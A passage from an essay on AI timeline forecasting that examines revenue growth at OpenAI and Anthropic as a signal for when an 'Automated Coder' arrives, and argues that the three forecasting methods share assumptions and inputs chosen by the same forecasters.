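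Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in which company is largest. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose two companies earn $10 billion each, and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold now that it makes up so much of the total. If it can, total AI revenue growth will have accelerated.

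### Why revenue can grow without better AI

Companies can also earn more without improving their models. Customers may take a year or two to find uses for an existing model. A company can move chips from research to serving customers, which raises revenue now but may slow its next model. It can also raise prices, which increases revenue if customers stay. Readers of the August post added that much AI revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large companies and from deals that suppliers had financed, and that this revenue could keep rising even if models did not improve.

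The supply of chips also limits revenue growth. If revenue grows tenfold in a year and computing power only threefold, revenue per unit of computing power has to more than triple. That requires higher prices, more efficient models, or using a larger share of chips to serve customers, and a company can't keep increasing that share for long.

Competition could instead make revenue understate what AI can do. Todd thinks AI is more likely to be priced below its value than above it, because open-source models compete fiercely with the leading companies. If several companies had an Automated Coder at the same time, they might have to sell it cheaply. Revenue also helps cause progress, since companies spend much of it on more computing power.

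The hardest number to choose is the leading company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecasters guess at it. In April the project suggested looking for the point where AI for coding was about to earn more than all software engineers combined. If, for illustration, 20 million engineers earned $50,000 each, that would be $1 trillion in total. A company that started at $65 billion and grew sixfold a year would reach that in 18 months, around March 2028. If the right figure were $5 trillion, it would take another 11 months.

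That is a fairly small delay for a fivefold error, but the revenue target is questionable. An AI could replace the engineers at the company that made it long before other businesses had rearranged their work to use it. The company might also prefer to keep its best model for its own research. In either case, the Automated Coder would arrive while revenue was still well below the target.

### How far the three methods are independent

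In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. Rescaling *AI 2027* to the observed pace also gave similar dates.

The methods use different data (METR's tasks, a staff survey and a company's sales), so one mistake could not easily affect all three directly. Agreement between them is therefore better evidence than one method alone.

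But the three methods share much of the calculation. In the full model, each is a way of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The model then uses the same forecasts of computing, staff and algorithms to predict when a company will build one. If chips arrive more slowly than expected, all three dates will be too early. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three would have a typical error of about 7 months. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be nearly 11 months, only slightly better than using one method.

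One person also chose the inputs to all three methods. Kokotajlo already had a date in mind from years of forecasting, and each method requires at least one number that nobody has measured, such as the revenue at the Automated Coder. The forecasters admitted that they might have unknowingly picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before setting his inputs. He and Kokotajlo had the same three methods, but their forecasts remained about as far apart as before, which suggests that personal judgement still strongly influenced the dates.

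The forecasters' confidence in August didn't last, and by November progress had accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance, according to Mowshowitz. They moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.
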